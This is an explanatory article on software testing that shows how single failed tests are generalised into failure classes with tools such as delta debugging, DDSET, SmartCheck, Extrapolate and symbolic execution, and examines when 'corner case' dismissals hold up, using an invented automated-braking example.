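# Turning failed tests into classes of failure, and judging whether rare failures can be ignored

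## What are a failure class and a corner case?

A failure class is a set of inputs or situations in which a system goes wrong for the same reason. A corner case is a situation in which several conditions coincide at the edge of what the system's designers expected, even though each condition may be ordinary on its own. A failed test shows that the system goes wrong on one input, and engineers then have to work out which other inputs go wrong for the same reason and whether any of them will occur in use. Quite often somebody dismisses the failure before anyone has investigated, by saying that it is only a corner case and will not happen in practice. That is sometimes right, but it is hard to check, partly because engineers use "corner case" in several senses and partly because the claim can be about the test, the world, harm or money.

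### Faults, failures and oracles

Much of the basic vocabulary comes from research on dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. A fault is the cause of an error, which is a wrong internal state that may or may not lead to a failure. Suppose a line of code in a booking program gives February 28 days in every year. That line is the fault, and it lies dormant until somebody tries to book a room for the end of February in a leap year. The program then computes a wrong date (the error) and refuses a valid booking for the 29th (the failure). In a neural network, the fault is seldom a single line of code and may instead be a gap in the training data.

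Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. That wording is apt, because deciding that two failures come from one fault is a judgement that later evidence can overturn. Their definition of failure also allows a system to fail while meeting its specification, if the specification described the job badly. So an engineer can't rule out a failure just by showing that the input lay outside the specification.

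Every test needs a test oracle, a rule or procedure that decides whether a run passed. For a sorting routine, the oracle can check that the output is in order and that no numbers are missing. For many programs, the oracle is much cruder and checks only whether the program crashed. *AutoDiDact* (2026), a paper on shortening failing inputs, starts from a single failing input and an oracle that checks only whether the failure persists. Such a crude oracle may accept malformed inputs. A failure is spurious when an invalid input, a wrong oracle or a flaw in the simulator causes it, rather than the system being tested.

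A failure also belongs to a single run, and a second run on the same input may pass. The classical technique for cutting a failing input down to its necessary parts assumes that a test gives the same result every time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) presents versions that don't need this assumption, for software that controls physical machinery such as lifts. When results vary, "this input fails" means that it fails with some probability.

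### A braking failure, invented for illustration

An invented test can make the definitions concrete. An automated car drives at 43.7 km/h along a simulated street after dark. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 11.2 m ahead, in 18 lux of light, about what good street lamps give. The car brakes too late.

Deciding whether the car braked "too late" requires an oracle, and collision is a poor one because it would count physically unavoidable crashes as software failures. With hard braking at 8 m/s², a car at 43.7 km/h needs about 9.2 m to stop once the brakes engage, so a very quick system could barely avoid the pedestrian. At 60 km/h it needs about 17.4 m, and no software could stop it within 11.2 m. In this example, the oracle instead fails any run in which the brakes engage more than half a second after the pedestrian becomes visible, whether or not the car hits anyone. Earlier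 braking lowers the impact speed even when it can't prevent a collision.

The input space is the set of all inputs that the system could receive. Three numbers locate the failed test in it, though a real input space has many more dimensions (rain, clothing, the pedestrian's direction, the angle of the van). A candidate for the failure class is every situation with a speed over 40 km/h, a distance under 12 m and light under 20 lux:

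*v* > 40 and *d* < 12 and *l* < 20

A symbolic description is an expression with variables or categories that stands for many concrete inputs. Kampmann, Havrikov and colleagues (2020), who built a tool for finding the circumstances of a failure, write such descriptions in terms of inputs because inputs determine everything a program does, so the circumstances of a failure must be properties of the input. For a car, this holds only if timing and sensor noise count as inputs.

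For text, a description is more like a pattern. *Abstracting Failure-Inducing Inputs* (Gopinath, Kampmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the example `((<expr>))`, where `<expr>` is a placeholder for any expression. In the small grammar that accompanies the paper, an expression can be a number, a variable, an expression with a sign in front, an expression in parentheses, or two expressions with an operator between them. Since expressions can contain expressions, the pattern covers infinitely many inputs, such as `((1))` and `((3 * 4))`. A developer learns from it that the program fails whenever double parentheses enclose an expression, which neither example could establish alone. The developer can also use the pattern to generate new failing inputs for checking a repair.

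A class can be wrong by including scenarios that don't fail or by leaving out failures from the same fault. Its precision is the share of its valid members that fail. Its coverage is the share of all failures from the same fault that the description includes. If a team runs 200 valid scenarios from the braking class and 170 fail, all from the one fault, precision is 85%. If the team also tests outside the class and finds 80 more failures from that fault, some of them at 36 km/h in near darkness, coverage is 170 out of 250, or 68%.

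Either precision or coverage is easy to maximize alone. A class that contains only the original test has perfect precision (if the failure repeats) but almost no coverage, and a class that contains every possible input has complete coverage but is useless. Precision also depends on how the team picks its 200 scenarios, because an even spread over the class can give a quite different share of failures than a sample that resembles real traffic. The single failed run fits "speed over 40" alone as well as it fits all three conditions together, so the team needs more tests to choose between these two definitions of the class.

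### Why one failed test says little about frequency

Suppose a log records speeds up to 130 km/h and distances up to 100 m, both in steps of 0.1, and light up to 1,000 lux in whole numbers. There are 1.3 billion possible combinations, and the failed test is one of them. That exact combination will hardly ever recur, but this is true of nearly every test, including tests of the most ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show whether the failure is rare or common. The candidate class contains about 2.2 million of the combinations (900 speeds, 120 distances and 20 levels of light), and a car encounters the class whenever it encounters any one of them.

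Counting combinations does not give a probability, because some combinations are more common in traffic than others. Estimating a probability requires the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs and situations the system meets in use. A delivery van on night shifts in an old town has a very different profile from a motorway coach. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* and other blog excerpts from the conference paper *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) list geography, roads, weather and the expected types of obstacle among the things a vehicle's profile must include.

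Testers deliberately depart from the profile. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that simulation commonly gives scenarios different weights than they have in use, so that engineers can test known rare events without waiting for them on the road. This is sensible, but it means that the share of runs that fail in a test campaign does not estimate the share that will fail in use. If ten of a hundred simulated runs fail, that may be only because the tester chose many scenarios on dark streets.

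The exposure of a failure class is how often the system meets members of that class, which engineers count per hour, per kilometre or per request. Total exposure grows with the size of the fleet. If one car meets the class once in 100,000 km, a fleet that drives a million kilometres a day meets it about ten times a day. Estimating exposure for the braking class would take a separate analysis of data on speed, distance and light together. Severity is how much harm a failure does when it occurs. A late brake in front of a pedestrian is severe, but a wrong song title on the dashboard is not, however often it appears.

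An odd-looking input can belong to an everyday class. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, amid reflecting red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. A driver may never see that exact scene again, but the child belongs to the class of people in yellow clothing, which includes the road workers drivers pass every working day.

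### Corner cases, edge cases and outliers

The terms "edge case" and "corner case" are usually explained geometrically. The input space is pictured as a box with one axis for each parameter. Pushing one parameter to its limit leads to an edge, and pushing several to their limits at once leads to a corner. If a loudspeaker distorts at full volume, that is an edge case, but it is a corner case if the distortion occurs only at full volume, with the bass at maximum and in humid air.

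Koopman, Kane and Black distinguish corner cases from edge cases differently. They define a corner case as a combination of normal operational parameters, such as an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A designer should expect each of these conditions, and only the combination might be rare. They define an edge case as a "rare situation that will occur only occasionally, but still ...". The icy road is an edge case only if the combination affects the system's behaviour in a new way that needs special design work; otherwise it is only a corner case. Some edge cases are not corner cases, such as a unique road sign, or a light haze that wouldn't trouble a human driver but makes the perception system fail.

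On this definition, whether a situation is an edge case depends partly on the design process. It stops being one once engineers have identified and handled it, and a move to another region or season can leave a different set of edge cases unresolved. "Rare" is also relative, and here means often enough to be a problem in a full-scale fleet. People who call a failure an edge case in this sense are therefore conceding that it needs attention, though they tend to intend roughly the opposite.

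An outlier, by contrast, is a data point far from the rest of the data. Koopman gives the example of training data in two clusters, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. A frozen road is far from both clusters, so it is an outlier. A road that is still damp after rain lies between them, and the system may treat it arbitrarily as dry or wet. It isn't extreme, but the data don't cover it either. Other cases belong to the distribution but are too rare to have appeared in training, such as a dry road that is slippery with spilled oil. The braking scenario need not be an outlier in any of these ways. The system might still brake late even if the training set contained many examples of dark streets at 43 km/h.

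The literature uses "edge case" and "corner case" inconsistently. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, found no unified definition of "edge case". They cite a proposal by Vater and colleagues to use "edge case" for the boundary of one parameter and "corner case" for combinations of normal parameters, but they review work on both together because authors so often use the terms interchangeably. They also regard anomalies as only a subset of edge cases, although some studies treat the two as the same. BSI's *Corner case* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values, so each value can be common. The note in BSI's *Edge case* (2022) is narrower and describes a corner case as a combination of *rare* values.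 The braking scenario can satisfy the first definition but not the second, because 43.7 km/h is not a rare speed.

Other definitions are not geometric. Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick, in *Corner cases in machine learning processes*, use the term for a new, rare or perhaps dangerous situation. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, note that some researchers mean rare combinations of inputs and others mean any erroneous behaviour. They choose the second meaning and define a corner case as any input that produces unexpected or incorrect behaviour. Koopman's 2026 essay comes close to this. It defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represent, so any mistake an automated vehicle makes without an equipment defect counts as one. These definitions suit people who collect failures to repair them, but they make "only a corner case" useless as a reason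 to dismiss a failure, because the label adds nothing beyond the fact that a failure occurred.

### Four claims in one dismissal

Someone who dismisses the late braking as a corner case may mean that the input is invalid. Perhaps the simulator placed the pedestrian inside the van, or produced a light reading that no real sensor could give. If so, the failure is spurious and the engineers should fix the test. But the claim needs care, because real systems can receive inputs that violate the expected format. A web server that crashes on a malformed request has failed, and an attacker can send that request repeatedly.

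The speaker may instead mean that the situation is rare. This claim has to be about how often the whole class occurs, since the exact values in a test are rare anyway. Evidence for it comes from the operational profile, because the failed test doesn't show how often the class occurs.

A third meaning is that the harm is small. That may be obvious on inspection for a song title, but it is false for the braking failure, even if no one was hurt that day. Koopman lists "no harm was done" among the stock defences of robotaxis and answers that a potentially severe event remains a safety issue even when luck prevents the injury. Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", which makes frequency and severity separate things to judge. Measuring how often a failure happens therefore doesn't show how severe it is.

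The speaker may also accept all of this and mean that the repair is not worth making. That decision depends on exposure and severity, as well as on the work and risk involved in the repair. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that a repair can introduce a new fault as a side effect. A team could reasonably leave a mild, rare failure alone for these reasons, if it has examined the class first.

The invented braking failure leaves two questions open. The first is how engineers get from one late braking to the class "over 40, under 12, under 20", and how they would find out if that class were wrong. The second is when the rarity of a correct class justifies leaving the fault in the car.

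## How can one failed input be turned into a general pattern?

Engineers generalize a failed input by cutting it down to the parts that matter for the failure and then testing which of those parts can change while the failure remains. Software can do most of this work when the input is text with a known structure, such as a formula, a web page or a program, because it can generate and test thousands of variants. The pattern is based on a finite number of tests, so it may include inputs that don't fail. It may also leave out inputs that fail for the same reason, which makes the fault look rarer than it is.

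### Shrinking the failing input

In July 1999, the Mozilla browser project had more than 370 unsimplified bug reports and recruited volunteers to shorten the failing web pages by hand. Zeller automated this work in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* with an algorithm called delta debugging, which deletes parts of an input and reruns the test to see whether the failure remains.

Delta debugging first splits the input into two halves and tests each one. If a half still fails, the algorithm starts again with only that half. If neither fails, it cuts the input into four pieces, tests each piece alone, and then tests the whole input with each piece removed in turn. The pieces get smaller until they are single characters or lines. In one case, printing an 896-line web page crashed Mozilla, and delta debugging reduced the page to the tag `<SELECT>`, which creates a list of choices in a form. It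 also cut the 95 user actions before the crash to three. The two reductions took 139 test runs, or 35 minutes on a PC of the time.

Delta debugging produces a "1-minimal" input, which means that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing input may still exist, because removing two elements at once might preserve the failure. Ruling this out would mean testing every subset of the input, and an input of only 30 characters has more than a billion subsets. Researchers are still trying to speed the method up, for example in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025).

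Deleting characters works badly on structured text. If the failing input is `((4))`, removing any one parenthesis leaves an unbalanced formula that the program rejects. *Growing a Test Corpus with Bonsai Fuzzing* (2021) describes this problem and two reducers that avoid it, hierarchical delta debugging and Perses, which use the input's syntax to decide what to cut.

A short failing input is easier to study, but it doesn't show how large its failure class is. Hypothesis' *Glossary*, part of the manual for a Python testing library, describes a test that requires a number to be below 10. The library tries 921 and 212, which both fail, then reports only the smallest failing number, 10. The requirement makes the class obvious here, but in a large program a developer who saw only "10" couldn't tell whether the fault affected one number or infinitely many. People often guess the class from the short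 input. In *Semantics-based Automated Web Testing* (2015), a reducer cut a failing formula down to `15/85/88`, which the researchers took to stand for two divisions in a row. From several such patterns, they suspected that the program grouped operators wrongly.

### From one formula to a pattern

DDSET, the algorithm presented in *Abstracting Failure-Inducing Inputs*, makes that guess automatically and then tests it. It needs one failing input, a test that detects the failure, and a grammar, a set of rules that define the well-formed inputs. The worked example uses a simple stand-in for a calculator, which fails whenever its input contains two opening parentheses in a row and, somewhere after them, two closing parentheses in a row. The failing input is `1 + ((2 * 3 / 4))`.

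DDSET first parses the formula to find out how the grammar's rules produce it. The whole formula is an expression made of the expression `1`, a plus sign and the expression `((2 * 3 / 4))`. The second of these contains another expression in parentheses, and so on down to the digits. The resulting tree gives every part of the formula a category, such as "expression", "operator" or "digit".

Each test that follows has one of three outcomes. "Fail" means the variant reproduces the original failure, and "pass" means the program accepts the variant and the failure doesn't occur. "Unresolved" means the program rejects the variant before the failure could occur. For example, a JavaScript interpreter might reject a script that follows the grammar but assigns a value to something that can't hold one. DDSET discards unresolved variants and generates new ones. If it counted them as passes, it would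 wrongly mark the replaced part as essential. Counting them as failures would mean accepting variants that the faulty code never processed.

DDSET next reduces the input with Perses, which tries to replace each expression with a smaller one from inside it. Replacing the whole formula with `((2 * 3 / 4))` preserves the failure, so Perses removes `1 +`. Replacing that with `(2 * 3 / 4)` makes the test pass, so Perses keeps both pairs of parentheses. Inside them, it can replace `2 * 3 / 4` with `4`, which leaves `((4))`.

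DDSET then works down the tree of `((4))` and replaces one part at a time with random text of the same category:

- It replaces the whole formula with random expressions. `100` and `2 + 3` pass, so the failure depends on something in the formula.
- It keeps the outer parentheses and replaces `(4)`. Variants such as `(7 + 2)` pass, so the inner parentheses matter too.
- It keeps both pairs and replaces `4`. Variants such as `((5 + 6))` all fail, so any expression will do.

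The pattern is therefore `((<expr>))`. DDSET generalises a part only after a long, unbroken run of failures, so a single pass is enough to prevent it.

### Parts that depend on each other

Replacing one part at a time can give a wrong pattern when a failure has several sufficient causes. In `((1)) + ((2 * 3)) - ((5))`, any one of the three double-parenthesized parts can be replaced with an ordinary expression, because the other two still trigger the failure. If DDSET combined these results, it would report `<expr> <op> <expr> <op> <expr>`, which matches many harmless formulas, such as `1 + 2 - 3`. DDSET therefore retests each replaceable part while also varying the others. If the failure disappears, it looks for replaceable parts further down the tree and arrives at `((<expr>)) <op> ((<expr>)) <op> ((<expr>))`.

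Reducing the input first doesn't always remove this problem. One minimal input that crashed Closure, Google's JavaScript compiler, contained the name `l_0` three times, and the crash happened only if at least two of the three names matched. Changing any one of them therefore didn't prevent the crash, but giving all three different names did.

Some parts of a failing input can change only together. For example, the program `v = 0; v = 1 / v` divides by zero. Renaming one `v` may break the program or remove the failure, but renaming all of them to `x` does neither. DDSET looks for identical pieces of text, replaces them all with the same random text, and links them in the pattern if the failure recurs every time. If the whole group can't change together, DDSET tries leaving out one member, then two. This handles inputs like `myval = "myval"; check(myval)`, in which the variable can have any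 name but the text in quotation marks must stay the same.

DDSET's patterns show developers which parts of a failing input must match. For example, the minimal input for a bug in Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, was `var {baz: baz => {}} = baz => {};`, which uses `baz` three times. DDSET's pattern links only the first two uses, meaning that they must match. The third is in a part that any variable declaration can replace.

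### How accurate were the patterns?

Gopinath and colleagues ran DDSET on 22 reported bugs in JavaScript, Clojure and Lua software and in the Unix commands `find` and `grep`. DDSET generalised all 22 inputs, some much more than others. For two of them, the only replaceable parts were spaces, comments and optional elements, which DDSET hides from the developer, so the pattern looked like an ordinary input. One `grep` pattern still had 61 of its 64 original characters, while a Closure input of 14 characters became three placeholders and one fixed character.

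Gopinath and colleagues then generated random inputs from each pattern. On average, 86.5% were valid, and 99.9% of the valid inputs failed again. The 99.9% is an estimate of precision. The share of valid inputs was much lower for some bugs, down to 36% for one in Closure. In that bug's pattern, the JavaScript grammar allowed almost any code on the left of an assignment, though the language permits only a few forms there. The 86.5% average is also inflated because the tests for `find` and `grep` had no "unresolved" outcome, so every input for those seven bugs counted as valid. Across the other 15 bugs, the average was about 80%.

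The 99.9% figure is also weaker evidence for rare kinds of input, because Gopinath and colleagues used random expansions both to build the patterns and to check them. A kind of input that the generator rarely produced would seldom appear in either step. They also didn't measure coverage, so their results don't show how many other inputs triggered the same faults.

DDSET needed 14,015 runs for the Rhino bug, and its totals ranged from 117 for a `grep` bug to 19,265 for one in Lua. The totals are high partly because DDSET used up to 100 runs to validate each step. Gopinath and colleagues argue that this takes no human time, since DDSET can start automatically after a failed test. That's reasonable for an interpreter that finishes in a fraction of a second, but if each run were a one-minute driving simulation, 14,015 runs in sequence would take almost ten days.

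### Patterns from property-based testing

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. An input that breaks the rule is a counterexample. *SmartCheck* (Pike, 2014) presents a tool that shrinks and generalises counterexamples for Haskell programs. Data in these programs already have a tree structure, so the tool doesn't need a separate grammar.

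One of Pike's examples is another calculator, with the rule that a formula has a result if it contains no division by a literal 0. The formula `(7 + 3) / (-5 + 5)` breaks the rule because its divisor is not a literal 0 but evaluates to 0. SmartCheck replaces `(7 + 3)` with random formulas and reports that `x / (-5 + 5)` fails for every `x`. In one suggested setting, it generates 30 replacements and accepts the generalisation if at least 20 of them meet the rule's precondition and all of those fail.

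SmartCheck replaces one part at a time without DDSET's retest. If both halves of a sum contain a hidden division by zero, the sum still fails when only one half is replaced, so SmartCheck may report that `x + y` always fails. Pike tells readers to interpret this as two claims, each about one half with the other held fixed, but a hurried developer could easily miss that.

Even so, generalisation made some very large counterexamples readable. A user of GenI, a language-processing package, had counterexamples of 200 to 300 lines, and SmartCheck reduced them to about 25 lines, mostly by replacing irrelevant fields with variables. The user told Pike that this got him "a huge chunk of the way there".

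SmartCheck can't express that two values must be equal. *Extrapolate* (Braquehais and Runciman, 2017) added repeated variables and side conditions. Its main example is a faulty sorting function that sorts the smaller elements before the first element of a list and the larger ones after it, but drops any later elements equal to it. The function passed 500 tests of whether its output was in order. It failed on the fourth test of whether each number occurs as often after sorting as before. The failing input was `0 [0,0]`, which means counting zeros in a list of two zeros.

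Extrapolate generalises this to `x (x:x:_)`. The colon separates an element from the rest of the list and the underscore means "anything", so the pattern covers any number `x` and any list that begins with two copies of it. Extrapolate ranks the possible generalisations from broadest to narrowest and reports the first whose tested instances all fail. For example, when testing the false claim that removing duplicates never changes a list, it rejects "any list" because the empty list passes, "at least one element" because `[0]` passes, and "at least two elements" because `[0,1]` passes. It then reports "two equal elements at the start", since every list it tests of that form fails.

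Extrapolate then searches for a wider pattern with a side condition. For the sorting function it finds that `x` is the first element and occurs again later. When Braquehais and Runciman also allowed it to use the function that counts occurrences, it found the exact class, in which `x` occurs more than once anywhere. All three descriptions have perfect precision, but their coverage differs. The table counts failing cases among all lists of three elements that contain only 0, 1 and 2:

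| Description | A failing case it leaves out | Failing cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| `x (x:x:_)` | `0 [0,1,0]` | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| `x (x:xs)` when `x` occurs in `xs` | `0 [1,0,0]` | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| `x xs` when `x` occurs more than once in `xs` | none | 21 of 21 (100%) |

Braquehais and Runciman compared Extrapolate with SmartCheck and Lazy SmallCheck, another Haskell tool, on four programs adapted from Pike's paper. Extrapolate's patterns were at least as general as the others on all four programs and more general on most. On the sorting function, Lazy SmallCheck returned `0 [0,0]` without generalising it, and a typical SmartCheck result was the number 9 with any list that begins 8, 17, 9, 9. On a parser that swapped the two operands of "and", only Extrapolate found a pattern. It also found the side condition that the operands must differ, since swapping identical operands changes nothing.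 Extrapolate took at most one second to find plain patterns and up to nine seconds to find side conditions.

This is encouraging, but the comparison is weak evidence because it covered only four small programs and the people who built one of the tools ran it. Extrapolate also depended on hints from its users, and found the exact class for the sorting function only after they supplied the counting function. It could not find the most general correct conditions for the calculator because they were too long.

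The comparison also found that SmartCheck's patterns for the calculator were too general in 96% of runs. For example, the pattern `x / (-5 + 5)` includes the case where `x` is `0 / 0`, but the rule doesn't apply to formulas that contain a literal division by zero. Such a formula is an invalid member of the class, like the impossible JavaScript assignments that DDSET generated. It doesn't count against precision, but a developer using the pattern to generate tests would have to filter it out.

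### Patterns that are too broad

Testing can show that a generalisation is wrong but can't prove it right unless it covers every case. Suppose that 1% of the expansions of a pattern don't fail. The chance that 100 independent random trials miss all of them is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so DDSET would accept the flawed generalisation more than a third of the time. Getting the chance down to 5% takes about 300 trials, in line with the statistical "rule of three" for events that haven't occurred yet.

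The 1% is how often the generator produces an exception, which can be quite different from how often users do. Suppose the calculator handles `((0))` correctly and fails on every other expression in double parentheses. The grammar has five kinds of expression, two ways to build a whole number and ten digits, so a generator that chooses evenly at each step produces a bare 0 with probability 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/10, or 1%. DDSET would miss the exception in about 37% of attempts and report `((<expr>))`. But users might type 0 more often than any other number, and then the pattern would be much less precise in use than in the test.

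If DDSET does find the exception, the result is hardly better, because it would discard an otherwise correct generalisation over one harmless case. Its patterns can't express "any expression except 0", so it tries the narrower categories "whole number" and "digit". Zero comes up even more often in those, so DDSET would almost certainly return `((4))`, the input it started from.

The Debugging Book, an online textbook, includes a simplified version of DDSET that reports a pattern that is too broad. The example is a function that should remove tags from a web page but fails on `<foo>"bar</foo>`. A quotation mark in ordinary text makes the function treat what follows as quoted, so it leaves the closing tag in place. The reported pattern is an opening tag, a quotation mark, any text and a closing tag. That includes `<b>"hi"</b>`, which passes because the second quotation mark cancels the first.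 If the generator chose evenly among the grammar's options, fewer than 1% of the random texts would cancel the first mark. The simplified version makes ten attempts per generalisation by default, so it would miss these texts more than nine times in ten. It also doesn't check that the same error recurs, so failures from different faults could end up in one pattern.

Even here, whether the pattern is too broad depends on the test oracle, which checks only for leftover angle brackets. The function still drops both quotation marks from `"hi"`. A stricter oracle would count that as a failure, so this apparent exception to the pattern is another symptom of the same fault.

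Some exceptions to a general pattern are almost impossible to find at random. Hypothesis' *Changelog* records a May 2026 correction that affects even a simple test that two numbers are equal. If the test fails with 0 and 1, a random replacement for the 0 will almost never be 1, so the test seems to fail whatever the number is. Hypothesis therefore used to add the comment "or any other generated value", which was misleading because the test passes when both numbers are 1. The corrected version first tries values borrowed from the other arguments. More random trials would have helped much less than trying the value most likely to disprove the generalisation.

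Extrapolate tests values in a fixed order, up to 500 by default, instead of drawing them at random, so the formula for random trials doesn't apply to it. It reliably finds exceptions among small, simple values, but repeating the test won't find an exception that first appears after the 500th value.

### Patterns that are too narrow

A pattern built around a minimised input can also miss inputs that trigger the same fault. Taken literally, `((<expr>))` covers only formulas with double parentheses around the whole, which excludes `1 + ((2 * 3 / 4))`, the formula DDSET started from. Most developers will sensibly extend the pattern to double parentheses anywhere in a formula, but that still leaves out `((1) + (2))`. The stand-in calculator fails on this formula too, because it begins with `((` and ends with `))`, even though no expression in it is enclosed in double parentheses. A developer who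 fixed only the handling of redundant parentheses would leave this failure in the program.

The same thing happens with the web page. The text `<b>x"</b>` fails for the same reason as the original, but the reported pattern excludes it because the quotation mark doesn't come directly after the opening tag. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that other syntactic patterns may produce the same bug. They also note that patterns can be too narrow because DDSET keeps a part fixed if it can't generate a valid replacement for it.

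A pattern that is too narrow can make a fault seem much rarer than it is. Suppose that a program with the faulty sorting function receives lists of ten numbers, each equally likely to be any of ten values. Nearly all of these lists are affected, since only about one in 2,750 has no duplicates. But the pattern `x (x:x:_)` covers only lists that begin with two equal numbers, which is one list in ten. Someone relying on it would estimate that 10% of lists are affected, and might dismiss the fault as a corner case.

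One remedy is to exclude the known class and search again. Pike's SmartCheck can do this by adding a condition to the rule so that new counterexamples must differ in form from those it has already generalised. For the sorting function, a tester who excluded lists that begin with two equal numbers would soon find `[0,1,0]`. Searching again finds more failures, but it can't show whether they come from the same fault. To find that out, engineers have to examine the program, for example its path conditions, which are the constraints an input must meet to send the program along a particular route through its code.

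### Later tools

Research since DDSET has mostly tried to replace plain grammar categories with richer conditions. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (2025) describes grammars with added logical constraints that inputs must satisfy to be valid in meaning as well as in form. Such constraints could exclude the impossible assignments that made most of the inputs for one Closure bug invalid, but someone would have to write the constraints first.

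Avicenna uses constraints to describe the failure itself. *How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (2025) explains that Avicenna learns a constraint on the input, solves it to generate new inputs, and uses those inputs to refine the constraint. This cycle comes from Alhazen, an earlier tool that learns from many passing and failing runs. A constraint can express an exception such as "any expression except 0", which a DDSET pattern can't.

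Both DDSET and Avicenna need a grammar, and for many programs nobody has written one. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) raises this objection to Avicenna and instead uses AI coding agents to express the conditions under which a bug occurs as property-based tests. These tests can describe complicated objects that have no textual grammar.

A few recent tools generalise tests without describing failures. *Teralizer* (2025) converts unit tests, which check single inputs, into property-based tests. *Generalizing Test Cases for Comprehensive Test Scenario Coverage* (2026) turns one test into a template with points that can vary, and derives further tests from it. The new tests may reveal new failures, but somebody would still have to group them.

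*How Execution Features Relate to Failures* argues for describing a failure by what the program did during the run rather than by the form of its input, because developers learn more from it. This approach works even when nobody has specified the program's inputs, but it can't easily generate new failing inputs, which is the main way to check a pattern like DDSET's.

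## How can program code show which failures belong together?

A program's code gives better evidence of whether two failures come from one fault than the form of the inputs, which can't settle the question. Engineers can compare the paths that failing and passing runs take through the code, or change the code and see which failures disappear.

### Running a program on symbols

Symbolic execution runs a program on variables instead of particular values, so that one run stands for many. This invented function calculates what a customer paid per item kept, leaving out the free gift that comes with orders over 100:

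```
def price_per_item(total, bought, returned):
    kept = bought - returned
    if total > 100:
        kept = kept - 1      # one item was a free gift
    if kept < 0:
        return 0
    return total / kept
```

The program divides by zero and crashes when a customer pays 150 for three items and returns two. To find other inputs that cause the same crash, a symbolic execution tool replaces the amount paid, the number of items bought and the number returned with the symbols *T*, *B* and *R*. After the subtraction, `kept` is *B* − *R*. The test `total > 100` can be true or false, so the tool splits the run into one copy with the constraint *T* > 100 and another with *T* ≤ 100. In the first copy, `kept` becomes *B* − *R* − 1. The tool splits each copy again at `kept < 0`, and at the division it checks whether `kept` can be zero.

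The constraints along a route add up to its path condition. For the crash, this is

*T* > 100 and *B* − *R* − 1 ≥ 0 and *B* − *R* − 1 = 0

which simplifies to *T* > 100 and *B* − *R* = 1. The tool passes this condition to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas. The solver might return an order of 101 with one item bought and none returned, or an order of 480 with nine bought and eight returned. Both crash.

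Unlike DDSET's patterns, which come from a sample of trials, a path condition follows from the code, so it has perfect precision if the tool models the program correctly. It can also reveal failures that random tests would almost never find. In *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2018) give the example of a nine-line function whose two inputs can each take 2³² values. Its path condition leads to a failing pair, 2 and 0. They also report that symbolic execution tools found nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing (testing with huge numbers of generated files) uncovered during the development of Windows 7.

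A path condition describes only one route through the code, so it can miss other failures caused by the same fault. If a customer pays 60 for two items and returns both, the function crashes at the same division, but the path condition is *T* ≤ 100 and *B* = *R*. Changing `kept < 0` to `kept <= 0` fixes both crashes, so most programmers would call this one fault with two path conditions.

### Grouping crashes by where they happen

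Automated testing produces far more failures than faults, and developers need to sort the failures before they can study them. The simplest way is to group crashes by the line of code where they occur. A slightly more detailed way uses the call stack, the list of functions in progress when the program crashed. Many fuzzers turn the last few entries of this list into a short value, called a stack hash, and treat crashes with the same hash as duplicates.

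These methods can merge failures from different faults. *Bucketing Failing Tests via Symbolic Analysis* (Pham, Khurana and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that adds 2ˣ, *x*! and the sum of the whole numbers up to *y*, where *x* and *y* are 0, 1 or 2. The function `power` wrongly returns 2 when *x* is 0, and `factorial` stops one step too early, which gives a wrong result when *x* is 2. A single check at the end compares the total with the correct answer. Six of the nine possible inputs fail, all at that check and with the same call stack, so both methods put the failures from both faults into one group.

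Grouping crashes by call stack can also split one fault across many groups, for example when several parts of a program call the same faulty function. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using over 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 C and C++ programs with 50 known faults. Grouping by the hash of the whole call stack rarely put different faults in the same group, but it split the crashes from a single fault in one program into 121 groups, and those from eight faults in another into 825.

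Using fewer entries of the call stack reduces splitting but makes merging more likely. For instance, a hash of only the last function call can't separate two faults in the same function.

Splitting makes a fault look rarer than it is, as a pattern that is too narrow does. On average, each of those 121 groups accounts for less than 1% of the fault's failures. Merging can hide a rare but severe failure among common, harmless ones. If the developer repairs the common fault and closes the report, the fault that causes the severe failure stays in the program.

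Crude grouping is still common because the alternatives take more work. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models find bugs, identifies crashes by a signature made from function names because tracing every crash to its cause by hand would be impractical. It may therefore count one defect several times if different call paths lead to it.

### Comparing failing runs with passing ones

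Pham and colleagues group failures by where each failing run diverged from the most similar passing run. Their tool stores each run's path condition as a list of constraints, in the order the run met them. For each failing run, it finds the passing run whose list shares the longest opening sequence with the failing run's list. The next constraint on the failing run's list is the "culprit constraint", which the tool treats as the reason for the failure.

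In the example with `power` and `factorial`, every run with *x* = 1 passes. The runs with *x* = 0 diverge from the passing runs when the program checks whether *x* is at least 1, so their culprit constraint is *x* < 1. The runs with *x* = 2 diverge at the next check, so their culprit constraint is *x* ≥ 2. The six failures therefore form two groups, one for each fault, and each group has a description a developer can read.

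Choosing the latest possible branch reflects an assumption that the program is almost correct and that a small change to its routes should repair it. The constraint describes the failing inputs, but it may not point to the faulty code. For example, if the program calls its functions in the order written, it first tests *x* ≥ 2 inside `power`, which handles *x* = 2 correctly, even though the mistake is in `factorial`.

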